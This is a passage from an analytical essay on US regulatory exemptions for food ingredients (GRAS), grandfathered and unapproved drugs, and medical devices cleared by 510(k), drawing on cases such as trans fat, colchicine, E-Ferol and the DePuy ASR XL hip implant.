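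Neltner and colleagues concluded that financial conflicts of interest were "ubiquitous". That follows almost directly from their method, since they counted a potential conflict whenever the manufacturer had employed or selected the person making the judgment. They did not check whether individual findings were wrong, and they acknowledged that a panelist might ignore the client's interests entirely. Several food safety experts challenged the study, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*. The two studies share authors, and by 2023 Neltner worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which had sued over the 2016 rule. But the counts come from public notices that anyone can check, and they show that nobody independent of the manufacturer makes the initial judgment.

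The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended in 2010 that the FDA minimize conflicts of interest and require companies to submit basic information about every GRAS finding. The FDA responded to the first recommendation with guidance on choosing panels, which it drafted in 2017 and finalized in 2022. The guidance isn't binding, and Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels from 2018 to 2020 had followed it.

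The FDA seldom formally rejects a notice. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of its latest proposal, gives the outcomes for human food through March 2025. Of the 1,144 notices the agency had finished with, it had no questions about 924 and found an insufficient basis in 17. Companies withdrew the other 203, about twelve times as many as the FDA rejected. A company may withdraw a notice only because it needs more data, so a withdrawal doesn't mean that the ingredient was dangerous, but the rejection rate of 1.5 percent still understates how often the FDA had doubts.

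### What the FDA never sees

These studies cover only the findings that companies chose to disclose. In 2011 Neltner and other researchers estimated, from public records and interviews with the food industry, that manufacturers had made another 1,000 GRAS findings without telling the FDA. A chart from that work, reprinted in an *Erratum* (2013) in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, divides the 4,646 GRAS substances then in use by who had judged them safe. The FDA had judged 944, or about a fifth, and an expert panel run by the flavor industry's trade association had judged 2,702.

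The FDA now estimates that 1,000 to 3,000 substances in human and animal food have not been disclosed to it. The upper bound is an assumption, so the true number could be outside that range. The agency has the legal power to remove an unsafe ingredient, but it has only this rough estimate of how many ingredients it doesn't know about.

The FDA often learns of a problem because someone gets hurt. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people, it asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had found that use of caffeine to be GRAS, and none had. Neltner and colleagues found no other case between 1997 and 2012 in which the FDA asked for a GRAS finding it had not received. In 2022, several hundred people reported falling ill after eating a lentil product from the meal company Daily Harvest, which suspected an ingredient called tara flour. The FDA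 had never evaluated tara flour, and in 2024 it concluded that the ingredient was not GRAS.

### Trans fat

Partial hydrogenation turns liquid vegetable oil into a solid fat that keeps well, and it also creates trans fat. Procter & Gamble began selling one such product, Crisco, in 1911. By 1958 partially hydrogenated oils were common in margarine and baked goods, and companies treated them as GRAS because of their long use.

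In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan put 59 healthy adults on three diets for three weeks each, varying the type of fat that supplied 10 percent of the calories. Compared with the main fat in olive oil, trans fat raised LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by 14 milligrams per deciliter and lowered HDL, the protective kind, by 7. Saturated fat raised LDL slightly more but did not change HDL. The dose of trans fat was several times what most Americans ate, and cholesterol is only an indicator of risk. In a 2006 review, Dariush Mozaffarian and colleagues pooled several studies that had followed people for years and measured heart disease itself at lower intakes. They found that getting 2 percent of calories from trans fat was associated with a 23 percent higher rate of coronary heart disease.

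The FDA first required food packages to list trans fat, starting in January 2006. It estimated that average trans fat intake from partially hydrogenated oils fell by 78 percent between 2003 and 2012, as companies changed their recipes. Fred Kummerow, a University of Illinois scientist who had studied trans fat for decades, petitioned for a ban in 2009 and sued in 2013 because the agency had not answered. Later that year the FDA tentatively decided that the oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe," and it finalized the decision in June 2015.

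Companies had until June 18, 2018, to stop using the oils. The FDA later allowed a few minor uses for another year and let companies sell food made before the deadline until January 2020. In a 2015 spending law, Congress provided that the oils would not count as unsafe additives before the deadline, which made it harder for consumers to sue over products sold in the meantime.

The FDA reversed the oils' status 25 years after the Dutch experiment, and it did not need a new statute to do so. Because the exemption depended on experts agreeing that the oils were safe, the agency only had to show that they no longer agreed. But the oils stayed on the market while the agency assembled its case, whereas the maker of a new additive has to make its case before selling it.

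Premarket review in 1958 would probably not have helped, since the damaging evidence came decades later. Mandatory notices wouldn't have helped either, because people already knew the oils were in food. The missing step was a routine review of old ingredients. In 2026, HHS, the health department that includes the FDA, announced that it had set up the FDA's first systematic process for reassessing substances already on the market.

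### The case for leaving it to companies

Companies defend the exemption mainly by arguing that it saves time. The FDA has 180 days, plus a possible extension, to evaluate a notice after accepting it for filing, and the law firm Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule* notes that companies have commonly waited five or six months just for the filing decision. A company with a harmless new fiber or enzyme could lose a year of sales. Self-certification avoids that delay without lowering the legal safety standard.

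Vinegar's long use is also good evidence that it is safe, but long use is weaker evidence when the possible harm is chronic. If an ingredient slightly raises the risk of heart disease over thirty years, neither consumers nor their doctors are likely to notice, as trans fat showed. The absence of known injuries from undisclosed ingredients is therefore only modest evidence that they are safe. The FDA lacks the data to estimate how much illness better disclosure would prevent.

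The most practical objection to requiring more review is that the FDA has limited staff. A trade association quoted by Nutritional Outlook (2026) questioned whether the agency could handle more notices without delaying products. Reviewing ordinary ingredients also takes time away from ingredients that need more attention.

Critics answer that the exemption no longer serves its purpose. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) argues that Congress meant it for ingredients such as oil and vinegar, and that it has since "swallowed the law". Pew says almost all new chemicals added directly to food over the preceding decade had come in through the exemption. It also pointed out that a voluntary system weakens the FDA, because companies can stop sending notices if the agency asks harder questions. Requiring notice would remove that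 option without making anyone wait for approval, so the industry's argument about speed is a weak objection to it.

### The 2026 proposal

On March 10, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore a rule requiring companies to report their GRAS findings. The agency published its proposal on August 11, 2026, and is taking comments until December 9. Companies could still make their own findings, but they would have to report them to the FDA. According to *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement* (Hahn, Fawell and Hannah, 2026), a company could start selling a new ingredient before it submitted the notice and continue while the FDA reviewed it. At an October webinar, officials repeated that the exemption from premarket approval would remain (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

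For one year after the rule took effect, a company could register an ingredient already on sale without submitting safety data. It would only have to give the ingredient's name, its uses and proof that it was on the market. A new ingredient would need a full notice. This gives companies a reason to start selling new ingredients before the rule takes effect, and Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) warns of such a rush. The FDA could later require a full notice for any registered ingredient.

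The FDA has a practical reason for the difference. It completed about 67 notices a year between 2015 and 2020. Its central estimate is that human food contains about 1,900 undisclosed substances, and fully reviewing them at that pace would take 28 years. The backlog exists because the agency didn't require notices earlier, so this part of the problem is lock-in. Hiring more staff or reviewing the riskiest ingredients first would shorten the wait. But the backlog can't explain why the FDA would let new ingredients onto the market before it has seen the evidence.

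The proposal's enforcement provisions are weak. It would not make it illegal to sell an ingredient without filing the notice, and the FDA would only treat the omission as one factor in deciding what to investigate. A company with a doubtful ingredient might reasonably prefer to risk an investigation than send the agency its data. The FDA estimates that the proposal would cost about $10.5 million a year in total, and between $7,800 and $53,100 for each affected small business. The burden would be greatest for the smallest companies, as Peltzman's account of fixed costs would predict.

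The rule may also fail in court. Morrison Foerster's *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure* (2026) notes that the FDA used to say it had no authority to require GRAS notices. The agency now relies on its power to regulate additives on its own initiative, which it says it can't use without knowing what is in food. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the FDA's old position could weaken its defense of the rule. Consumer Reports, by contrast, cites a legal analysis concluding that the FDA could go further and require review before sale.

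Congress could supply the penalty missing from the FDA's proposal. The Better Food Disclosure Act, a Senate bill described in JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS*, would classify food containing an unlisted GRAS substance as adulterated.

States could act too, since the proposal does not expressly preempt their laws. California passed a ban on several additives in 2023, to take effect in January 2027. New York's legislature went further, passing a bill that would have banned three additives and required companies to disclose the ingredients they had judged GRAS themselves. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it because it would have made public the safety evidence for ingredients already in use, which the federal proposal would not. The bill passed the state Assembly 106 to 32, but Hochul vetoed it in November (Post-Journal,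 *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill*, 2026).

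## Drugs already on sale when testing laws arrived

American drug law has an exemption much like the one for food ingredients. A drug needs no approval if experts generally recognize it as safe and effective for its labeled use and people have used it widely enough or for long enough. Food companies routinely rely on the food exemption, but the courts have left drug makers almost no room to use the drug one. Most of the untested drugs on the American market are there instead because they, or something like them, were on sale before the testing laws.

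A 1906 federal law banned adulterated and misbranded drugs but let companies sell a drug without approval. In 1937 one company dissolved the antibiotic sulfanilamide in poisonous diethylene glycol, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required the maker of a "new drug" to show the FDA that it was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress also required makers to prove that the drug works.

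The 1938 act exempted drugs already on sale, but the 1962 amendments required the FDA to re-examine every drug it had approved since 1938. The amendments included a small exemption for drugs that had never needed approval.

| When the drug went on sale | Proof of safety | Proof of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 25, 1938, and unchanged since | Exempt | Exempt |
| 1938 to 1962, with FDA approval | Before sale | FDA review after 1962 |
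| 1938 to 1962, as a copy of an approved drug | None of its own | Same review as the drug it copied |
| After 1962 | Before sale | Before sale |

### What a drug must show to stay exempt

To keep the 1938 exemption, a drug must have been on the market before the act, and its labeling must still make the same claims about how to use it. The clause doesn't mention composition, but the FDA requires that to be the same too, because it takes "drug" to mean the whole finished product, including the inactive ingredients.

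The 1962 exemption covers only the effectiveness requirement, and it expressly applies only to drugs whose composition and labeling have not changed. The drug must also have been on sale the day before the amendments took effect, and on that day it must not have been legally a "new drug" or covered by an approved application.

The FDA's *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011), a guide to the agency's enforcement policy, explains why so few drugs qualify. Over the decades, makers have usually changed something, such as the drug's formulation, its strength, how patients take it or the condition it treats. A company that has sold the same sedative since 1930 could lose the exemption by using a different binder in the tablet or by recommending it for children. The company must also prove that nothing changed, which could mean finding a recipe and a label from the 1930s. The FDA thinks it unlikely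 that any prescription drug now on sale qualifies, though it calls the existence of such a drug "at least theoretically possible".

As written, the exemption is much narrower than the one for coal boilers, which only a major modification could end. Yet in the same guide the FDA estimated that as many as several thousand drug products, containing several hundred active ingredients, were on sale without the approval they needed. The FDA didn't have complete records of these products or enough staff to act against them all at once, so most stayed on sale. As with the boilers, enforcement mattered more than the terms of the exemption.

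### The review of drugs approved before 1962

The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to make the first judgment on the drugs approved only for safety. The work began in April 1966, according to the academy's report *The Drug Efficacy Study*. Thirty panels of six professionals each took a class of drugs. Together they covered more than 3,400 products and about 16,000 claims about what those products could treat.

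The FDA then reviewed the panels' reports and published its own findings, a process called the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI. If the agency found a drug effective, the maker still had to get the drug's approval updated. If the agency did not find it effective, the maker could request a hearing before having to withdraw it. Each finding also applied to copies of the drug. Copies outnumbered approved drugs because the FDA had let companies sell them without applying for approval.

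By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 (about 30 percent of the total) not effective, with 167 undecided. "Not effective" meant that nobody had produced substantial evidence that the drug worked for its labeled uses, so some of these drugs may still have worked. But doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years without that evidence.

Three Supreme Court decisions in 1973 kept the review workable. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, the Court let the FDA refuse a hearing to a company that had no well-controlled studies to present. It also held that experts can't "generally recognize" a drug as effective without the kind of evidence an approval requires, so drug makers couldn't take the route that food companies still use. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger*, the Court ruled that an approved application for an original drug also covered its copies,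 so their makers couldn't claim the 1962 exemption. Otherwise companies that had skipped the application would have escaped the review that the original applicant went through. The third decision, involving Bentex Pharmaceuticals, confirmed that the FDA could itself decide whether a product was a new drug.

The review's weak point was the FDA's policy of letting drugs stay on sale while their proceedings were open. A maker whose drug was likely to fail could gain years of sales by asking for a hearing.

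Tablets combining estrogen with a male hormone, sold for hot flashes that estrogen alone had not relieved, show how long the review of drugs already on sale could take. Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years, FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026) reports that two makers requested hearings in 2003. The successor to one withdrew its request in 2011, and the other, Syntho Pharmaceuticals, withdrew in August 2025. The FDA did not conclude the matter until May 2026, when it found that the tablets lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. The title of an August notice listed in ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026) indicates that the FDA has since put off the effective date twice.

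During those years the FDA refused to accept applications for generic versions, so while a drug's value was in doubt, its existing makers could keep selling it without new generic competitors. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* still lists five open entries, including one for amphetamines, sixty years after the panels started work.

### Phenylephrine

The FDA soon decided that reviewing nonprescription drugs one product at a time would take too many resources. In 1972 it began reviewing them by class instead, with a panel for antacids, another for cold remedies and so on. Each class review produces a "monograph", a rule that lists the permitted ingredients, doses and labels. Any company that follows the monograph can sell its product without applying for approval.

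The decongestant phenylephrine went through this review. According to Bishop's *Background and Regulatory History of Oral Phenylephrine*, the FDA proposed in 1985 to recognize it as safe and effective and did so in its 1994 final monograph. Phenylephrine became more important to the industry after 2006, when Congress required pharmacies to keep its main competitor, pseudoephedrine, behind the counter because people were making methamphetamine from it.

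In September 2023 an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously that the evidence did not support oral phenylephrine as a decongestant at the monograph dose. In November 2024 the agency proposed removing it. The FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order OTC000036* states that the two oral forms "are not effective". The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents the makers, objected that no data since the previous review in 2007 justified a change. According to RAPS's *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from use*, it also pointed out that phenylephrine is the only oral decongestant people can buy without restrictions. The lack of an unrestricted alternative is a good reason to give companies time to reformulate, but a weak reason to keep a decongestant that doesn't work.

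The comment period on the FDA's proposal closed in May 2025. Companies can keep selling oral phenylephrine until a final order takes effect, which under the proposal would be a year after the order is published, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph*. The FDA never suggested that the drug was dangerous at the usual dose. People lose the money they spend on it and the relief they might have had from something else, and injury reports don't record either loss.

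### E-Ferol

DESI covered drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 and copies of them. It did not cover older prescription drugs that the FDA had never approved. For a time, the FDA took no action against these drugs or new products that resembled them.

One such product was E-Ferol, a vitamin E solution that hospitals added to the intravenous feeding of premature babies. Doctors had used injectable vitamin E in such babies since at least 1949, but E-Ferol had more vitamin E and relatively high concentrations of two polysorbates, chemicals that keep the oily vitamin mixed with water. *Morbidity and mortality among low birth weight infants* (Arrowsmith, Faich and colleagues, 1989) reports that its sellers had not tested it for safety. Babies who received it developed liver failure, kidney failure and fluid in the abdomen. HHS's *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs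 Initiative* (2021) reports 38 deaths and 43 serious injuries, and says later research points to the polysorbates as the likely cause.

The FDA had some warning about E-Ferol. A hospital pharmacist in Fairfax told the Los Angeles Times about calling the agency in October 1983 because the product seemed suspicious. The FDA replied that E-Ferol was unapproved but that it saw "no imminent health danger", and the manufacturer told the pharmacist that the drug didn't need approval. The Fairfax hospital never used it. In January 1984 a hospital in Spokane, worried about infant deaths, asked the FDA for any toxicity studies and learned only that the drug was unapproved. The agency investigated the syndrome in April.

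E-Ferol was a new formulation, so neither grandfather clause protected it. It reached hospitals because the FDA had been tolerating products of this kind, and its maker could plausibly treat it as another version of an old drug. After a congressional committee criticized the agency that November, the FDA extended its enforcement policy to all unapproved prescription drugs. Thousands of unapproved products were still on sale two decades later.

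### Colchicine

Under an enforcement policy adopted in June 2006, the FDA would first go after unapproved drugs that were dangerous, ineffective or fraudulent, and it would use the prospect of a temporary monopoly to encourage the makers of the others to apply for approval. When one company won approval for a drug that others sold without it, the FDA would normally give the others about a year before acting against them. If a second company needed two years to get approval, the first would have the market to itself for about a year.

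The agency revised the policy in 2011 and added its own cut-off date, September 19 of that year. It would act against unapproved drugs already on sale on that date in order of priority, but could act immediately against any introduced later.

People have treated gout with colchicine, a plant extract, for about two centuries. Several American companies sold it without approval, for around 10 cents a pill. One of them, URL Pharma, ran a trial comparing two doses with a placebo in 184 people having gout attacks. Pain fell by at least half within a day in 38 percent of those on the low dose, 33 percent on the high dose and 16 percent on the placebo. About 77 percent of the high-dose group got diarrhea, compared with 23 percent of the low-dose group.

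In July 2009 the FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, for gout attacks and for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. By law the company also received exclusive rights to market it for gout for three years and for the rare disease for seven. It sued the other makers, and in 2010 the FDA ordered them to stop. The price rose to about $5 a pill. For a patient taking two pills a day, the monthly cost rose from $6 to $300, according to the magazine The Rheumatologist.

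KFF Health News' *The High Price of FDA Approval* reports that pharmacies filled about 3.5 million colchicine prescriptions in 2009. If each had been for 30 pills, the higher price would have added more than $500 million a year to what patients and insurers paid. URL Pharma attributed the price to the cost of testing, research and educating doctors. It offered some lower-income patients a $5 monthly copayment, but insurers and government programs still had to pay the rest.

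The FDA had received reports of 120 deaths from interactions between unapproved colchicine and other drugs. Janet Woodcock, then its head of drug evaluation, argued that without the review and proper labeling "the old standard of care would likely have continued". Some rheumatologists disagreed, including Edward Fudman, who practiced in Texas. He told The Rheumatologist that nobody used the high dose anymore and that the company had "set up a straw man to knock it down". A later study involving Harvard's Aaron Kesselheim concluded that patients had gained little, according to Harvard Medical School's *How Marketing Exclusivity Led to Higher Drug Costs, Questionable Benefits*. The interaction warnings were probably worth having, but the FDA could have publicized the danger without giving one company the market.

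Ending the exemption in practice thus replaced several incumbents with one. The old makers had kept their place because their drug was old and the FDA left it alone. Now URL Pharma had the only approval, and its competitors needed an application to sell a pill they had been selling for years. The FDA openly offered this advantage as a reward, so URL Pharma didn't have to capture the agency to get it. The FDA could approve a generic for gout after three years if someone applied, as the lawyer Kurt Karst notes in Ullman's *Colcrys Approval Triggers Questions* (2010), but a company would first have to think the application worth its cost.

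### The fight over the enforcement policy

In November 2020 HHS, the FDA's parent department, withdrew the policy. HHS's *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* relies mostly on a 2017 study of 34 drugs by researchers at Yale and the University of Utah. Among the 26 drugs with available prices, the median increase was 37 percent, and colchicine's price rose by 3,323.5 percent. Twenty-four of the 34 drugs ran short after the FDA acted, typically for about seven months. Of 19 drugs that won approval, only two were supported by new clinical trials, and the rest by published literature and comparisons with older products.

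HHS also accused the FDA of changing its position on the law. In 1980 the FDA had said common intravenous fluids such as salt water did not need approval because they had been on sale in glass bottles before 1938. Until 2016 it gave phenobarbital, a sedative, as an example of a pre-1938 drug. HHS asked the public which other old drugs might be exempt.

The new administration reversed the 2020 notice in May 2021, in a notice signed by Woodcock, by then acting head of the FDA, and Health Secretary Xavier Becerra. They found no evidence that HHS had told the FDA about the 2020 notice beforehand. They also objected that it treated an old active ingredient as enough to exempt a new product, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that "drug" in this part of the law means the whole product. The distinction matters for products like E-Ferol, which contained a familiar vitamin but was probably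 dangerous because of what the maker had mixed with it.

HHS counted 45 actions since 2006 that had removed hundreds of potentially unsafe drugs from the market. These drugs included unapproved versions of quinine, which the FDA had linked to 93 reported deaths since 1969. A pattern of heart and kidney problems was enough reason to require proper warnings, even though such reports don't prove that the drug caused the deaths. By 2021 there were five approved quinine capsules, four of them generic, so requiring approval doesn't always leave a drug with a single seller permanently.

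The 2021 notice is less convincing on prices. It criticizes the Yale and Utah study for not adjusting for four years of inflation, but inflation would account for only a small part of a 37 percent rise and almost none of the rise in colchicine's price. It does correct the earlier notice's claim that the policy was to blame for the price of Daraprim, an infection drug that rose from $13.50 to $750 a tablet in 2015. Daraprim had been fully approved for decades, and no other company had obtained approval for a generic.

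The 2021 notice left the 2011 guide withdrawn, promised new guidance and said that the FDA would meanwhile continue to set priorities by risk. Unapproved drugs are still illegal, but a company thinking of paying for a trial no longer has written assurance that the FDA will act against its competitors after roughly a year.

The FDA had already used a different method for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that several companies sold without approval. In 1997 it declared all oral versions new drugs. Because patients had no adequate substitute, it gave every maker three years to get approved, later extended to four. A common deadline lets several companies qualify before any has to leave, so it needn't create a monopoly. But the FDA has to choose the drug and enforce the date, which takes more staff time than waiting for a company to come forward. The maker of Synthroid, a levothyroxine brand,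 tried to avoid the requirement by arguing that its product was already generally recognized as safe and effective, but the FDA rejected the argument in 2001.

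## Medical devices cleared by comparison with older ones

When Congress extended premarket review to medical devices in 1976, it exempted devices already on sale, as it had exempted old drugs. But it also let new devices share the exemption if they were similar enough to the old ones. This arrangement still governs most new devices that need any review at all, and it has come to determine which injured patients can sue.

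Until Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which sort devices into three classes by risk, companies could sell a new device without federal approval. The main reason for the change was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million American women used between 1970 and 1974. By the middle of 1975 it had been linked to 16 deaths, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

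| Class | Examples | Usual route to market today |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Elastic bandages, examination gloves | Mostly exempt from review |
| II (moderate risk) | Powered wheelchairs, surgical drapes | Mostly comparison with an earlier device |
| III (high risk) | Replacement heart valves, pacemakers | Full approval, with exceptions for older types |

Full approval, which the FDA calls premarket approval, requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. The maker submits its studies, design and manufacturing methods. The FDA then weighs the device's likely benefits against its risks. In the 1980s, the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each review.

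The 1976 law let Class III devices already on sale stay on the market until the FDA ordered their makers to apply for approval. A new device could join them if it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one, known as its predicate. The maker argues that the two are equivalent in a notice called a 510(k), after a section of the law. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the average 510(k) review took 20 hours.

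Congress had good reason to allow this, because if only the old devices had been exempt, their makers would have had the market to themselves while competitors sought approval, much as URL Pharma later had the colchicine market to itself. In 1982 the head of the FDA described the 510(k) as "a procompetition mechanism". But it helped only competitors whose devices were similar to the old ones. A device unlike anything sold before 1976 went into Class III automatically, even if its risk was low, and stayed there unless the FDA reclassified it.

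### What "substantially equivalent" means

In 1990 Congress defined "substantial equivalence" between a new device and an older one, called its predicate. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reproduces the definition. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must show that the differences leave it as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and raise no different questions about safety. The FDA can require clinical data as evidence, but it doesn't have to.

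The 1990 law also allowed a device that had itself been cleared through a 510(k) to serve as a predicate, so comparisons can form a chain along which small changes add up. Suppose 3 percent of patients need a second operation with the original version of an implant, and each new version raises that rate by a tenth, too little for a laboratory comparison to reveal. After ten new versions the rate would be 7.8 percent, although each version looked equivalent to the one before.

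In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) notices and gave full approval to 32. Most of the cleared devices were not high-risk, so the ratio alone doesn't show that dangerous products were escaping review. But the Court in *Lohr* cited a 1983 congressional report that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 high-risk Class III devices introduced since 1976 had entered the market by comparison with older ones.

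### The ancestry of a hip implant

An artificial hip has a ball that turns in a cup, and in a metal-on-metal hip both surfaces are metal. The FDA put such hips in Class III. In July 2008 it cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, through a 510(k).

The clearance record, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*, lists seven earlier products as predicates. DePuy described the change as adding larger cup sizes to a design it was already selling. The FDA had cleared that design in August 2005. Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* shows that DePuy had compared it with another of its metal-on-metal cups, a hip system from Wright Medical, and a set of heads and adapter sleeves cleared in 1997. Neither record includes clinical data.

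Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the comparisons back through more than five decades and 95 devices to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery (revision) far more often than with other hips, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). A new hip could therefore be as safe as these three and still be unsafe.

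The ASR XL also combined features from different predicates. Earlier products had a similar surface, metal-on-metal contact or a large head, but none had all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". It is a serious weakness in the method because comparing parts separately can miss a problem that arises only when they work together.

Two months after the 2008 clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the ASR XL were having revision surgery at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the implant's revision rate at about 13 percent within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy began a worldwide recall in August 2010.

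Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem. At those rates, a trial with 200 patients in each group would have recorded about 26 revisions with the ASR XL and 6 with other hips. That difference would be easy to see, but it would take five years to appear in full. The Australian registry had enough patients to detect a difference after nine months, which is a reason to track implants after sale as well as test them before.

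This implant's history shows that the FDA could follow the statute correctly at each step and still clear a high-risk implant that nobody had tested in patients. Researchers traced the implant because it had failed, so its history can't show how often the method goes wrong. The chain was also shorter than the count of 95 devices suggests, because that count includes stems, heads and other parts that branch off from one another.

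### Predicates that makers had withdrawn

A recalled device could still serve as a predicate. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, said in 2012 that the law obliged the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. Companies usually withdraw a failing product voluntarily before any such order, so the worst predicates often remained available. A law passed that year gave the FDA some means of addressing this problem, but RAPS reported that it was less direct than some advocates had wanted.

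The exemption for old Class III devices was also supposed to be temporary. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for either requiring full approval for each remaining type or moving it to a lower class. At the end of 2012, 19 types of Class III device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still enter the market through a 510(k). In January 2013 the FDA proposed closing that route for the hips, and full approval became mandatory in May 2016, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. That was 40 years after the amendments and almost six years after the recall.

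The Court in *Lohr* attributed the early delay to the work each approval took, the growing number of devices and the FDA's limited resources. As with unapproved drugs, an exemption lasted because the agency had to end it one product type at a time.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the government, whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation. In 2011, the institute's committee concluded that the process was not designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness, with some exceptions, and couldn't be made to do so while equivalence remained the standard. When the FDA sorted the old devices into classes, its advisory panels considered the risks of each type but did not evaluate individual products. The committee advised against spending more money to improve the process. It wanted the FDA to gather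 the information needed to design a new process for Class II devices, and Congress to then enact that process.

The committee did not find a public health crisis. It thought the long use of older devices gave some confidence in them, but it also found the data collected after devices went on sale too poor to measure their safety. Long use is weak evidence of safety when harm can go unnoticed, as with food ingredients.

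Shuren replied that the process "should not be eliminated" and that the FDA was already making many of the improvements the committee wanted, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, also rejected the central recommendation and repeated its opposition at an FDA meeting that September, as Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report* reports. The industry complained that the process had become too slow and burdensome. The committee said nobody had the information to tell whether the process helped or hindered innovation.

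Fifteen years later, equivalence is still the standard. This is partly because the industry opposed changing it, but probably more because of the work a change would involve. Reviewing the 3,148 devices cleared in 2005 would have occupied about 31 reviewers for a year at 20 hours per equivalence review, compared with almost 1,900 at the 1,200 hours needed for full approval. These hours are old averages, and a replacement for Class II could take much less work than full approval. Even so, Congress would have to pay for a far larger agency or accept fewer new devices. This is lock-in, because the early choice of a quick review allowed the market to grow until the FDA no longer had enough staff to review devices any other way.

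Full approval also fails to catch some unsafe devices. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved during one decade later had serious recalls, according to a study described in RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. These are the riskiest devices, so the figure can't be compared directly with recalls of 510(k) products. Rita Redberg, one of the three researchers who traced the hip, told UCSF in *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even full approval doesn't always involve a randomized trial.

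### Why a patient could sue over a pacemaker lead

Under the 1976 law's preemption clause, no state may impose a device safety requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. Congress wrote the clause because California and other states had started regulating devices themselves. The clause doesn't mention lawsuits, and the Supreme Court needed two cases to work out how it applied to them.

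In October 1982 Medtronic notified the FDA of a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Within two months the agency found it substantially equivalent to older leads. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued in Florida for negligence and strict liability.

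Medtronic argued that the clearance amounted to a federal requirement to keep the lead's design, so a Florida jury couldn't penalize the company for using it. The Court disagreed, because the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had let Medtronic sell the lead without full approval but had never required a particular design. Its letter had also warned the company not to present the clearance as an endorsement.

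The Court also considered what Congress wanted to preserve. The exemption let new makers compete on the same terms as companies already selling devices in 1976, and patients could sue those companies. Nothing suggested that Congress wanted to give the new makers more protection from lawsuits than the companies they were copying.

Lohr's claims about manufacturing and labeling also survived. The federal rules on those subjects covered almost every device, and the Court held that such general rules did not displace the state's general duty of care. It added that a state can allow "parallel" claims, which seek damages for conduct that also breaks a federal rule, because they add nothing to what federal law requires.

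### Why a patient could not sue over a catheter

In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. Riegel survived after an emergency bypass. He and his wife sued, alleging defects in the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture. Unlike the pacemaker lead, the catheter had gone through full approval, in 1994.

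The Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion first found that federal law had imposed requirements specific to the catheter, because the FDA had judged that particular design safe and effective and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without permission. Scalia wrote that full approval "is federal safety review", whereas the clearance in the pacemaker case had been an exemption from it.

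The Court then considered whether New York's liability rules were state "requirements". Five justices in *Lohr* had thought that negligence and strict liability could be, since a company that must pay damages for a design is under pressure to change it. The Court adopted that view, so a jury could not require a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved. Scalia added that juries see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so they may undervalue a risky device that saves lives.

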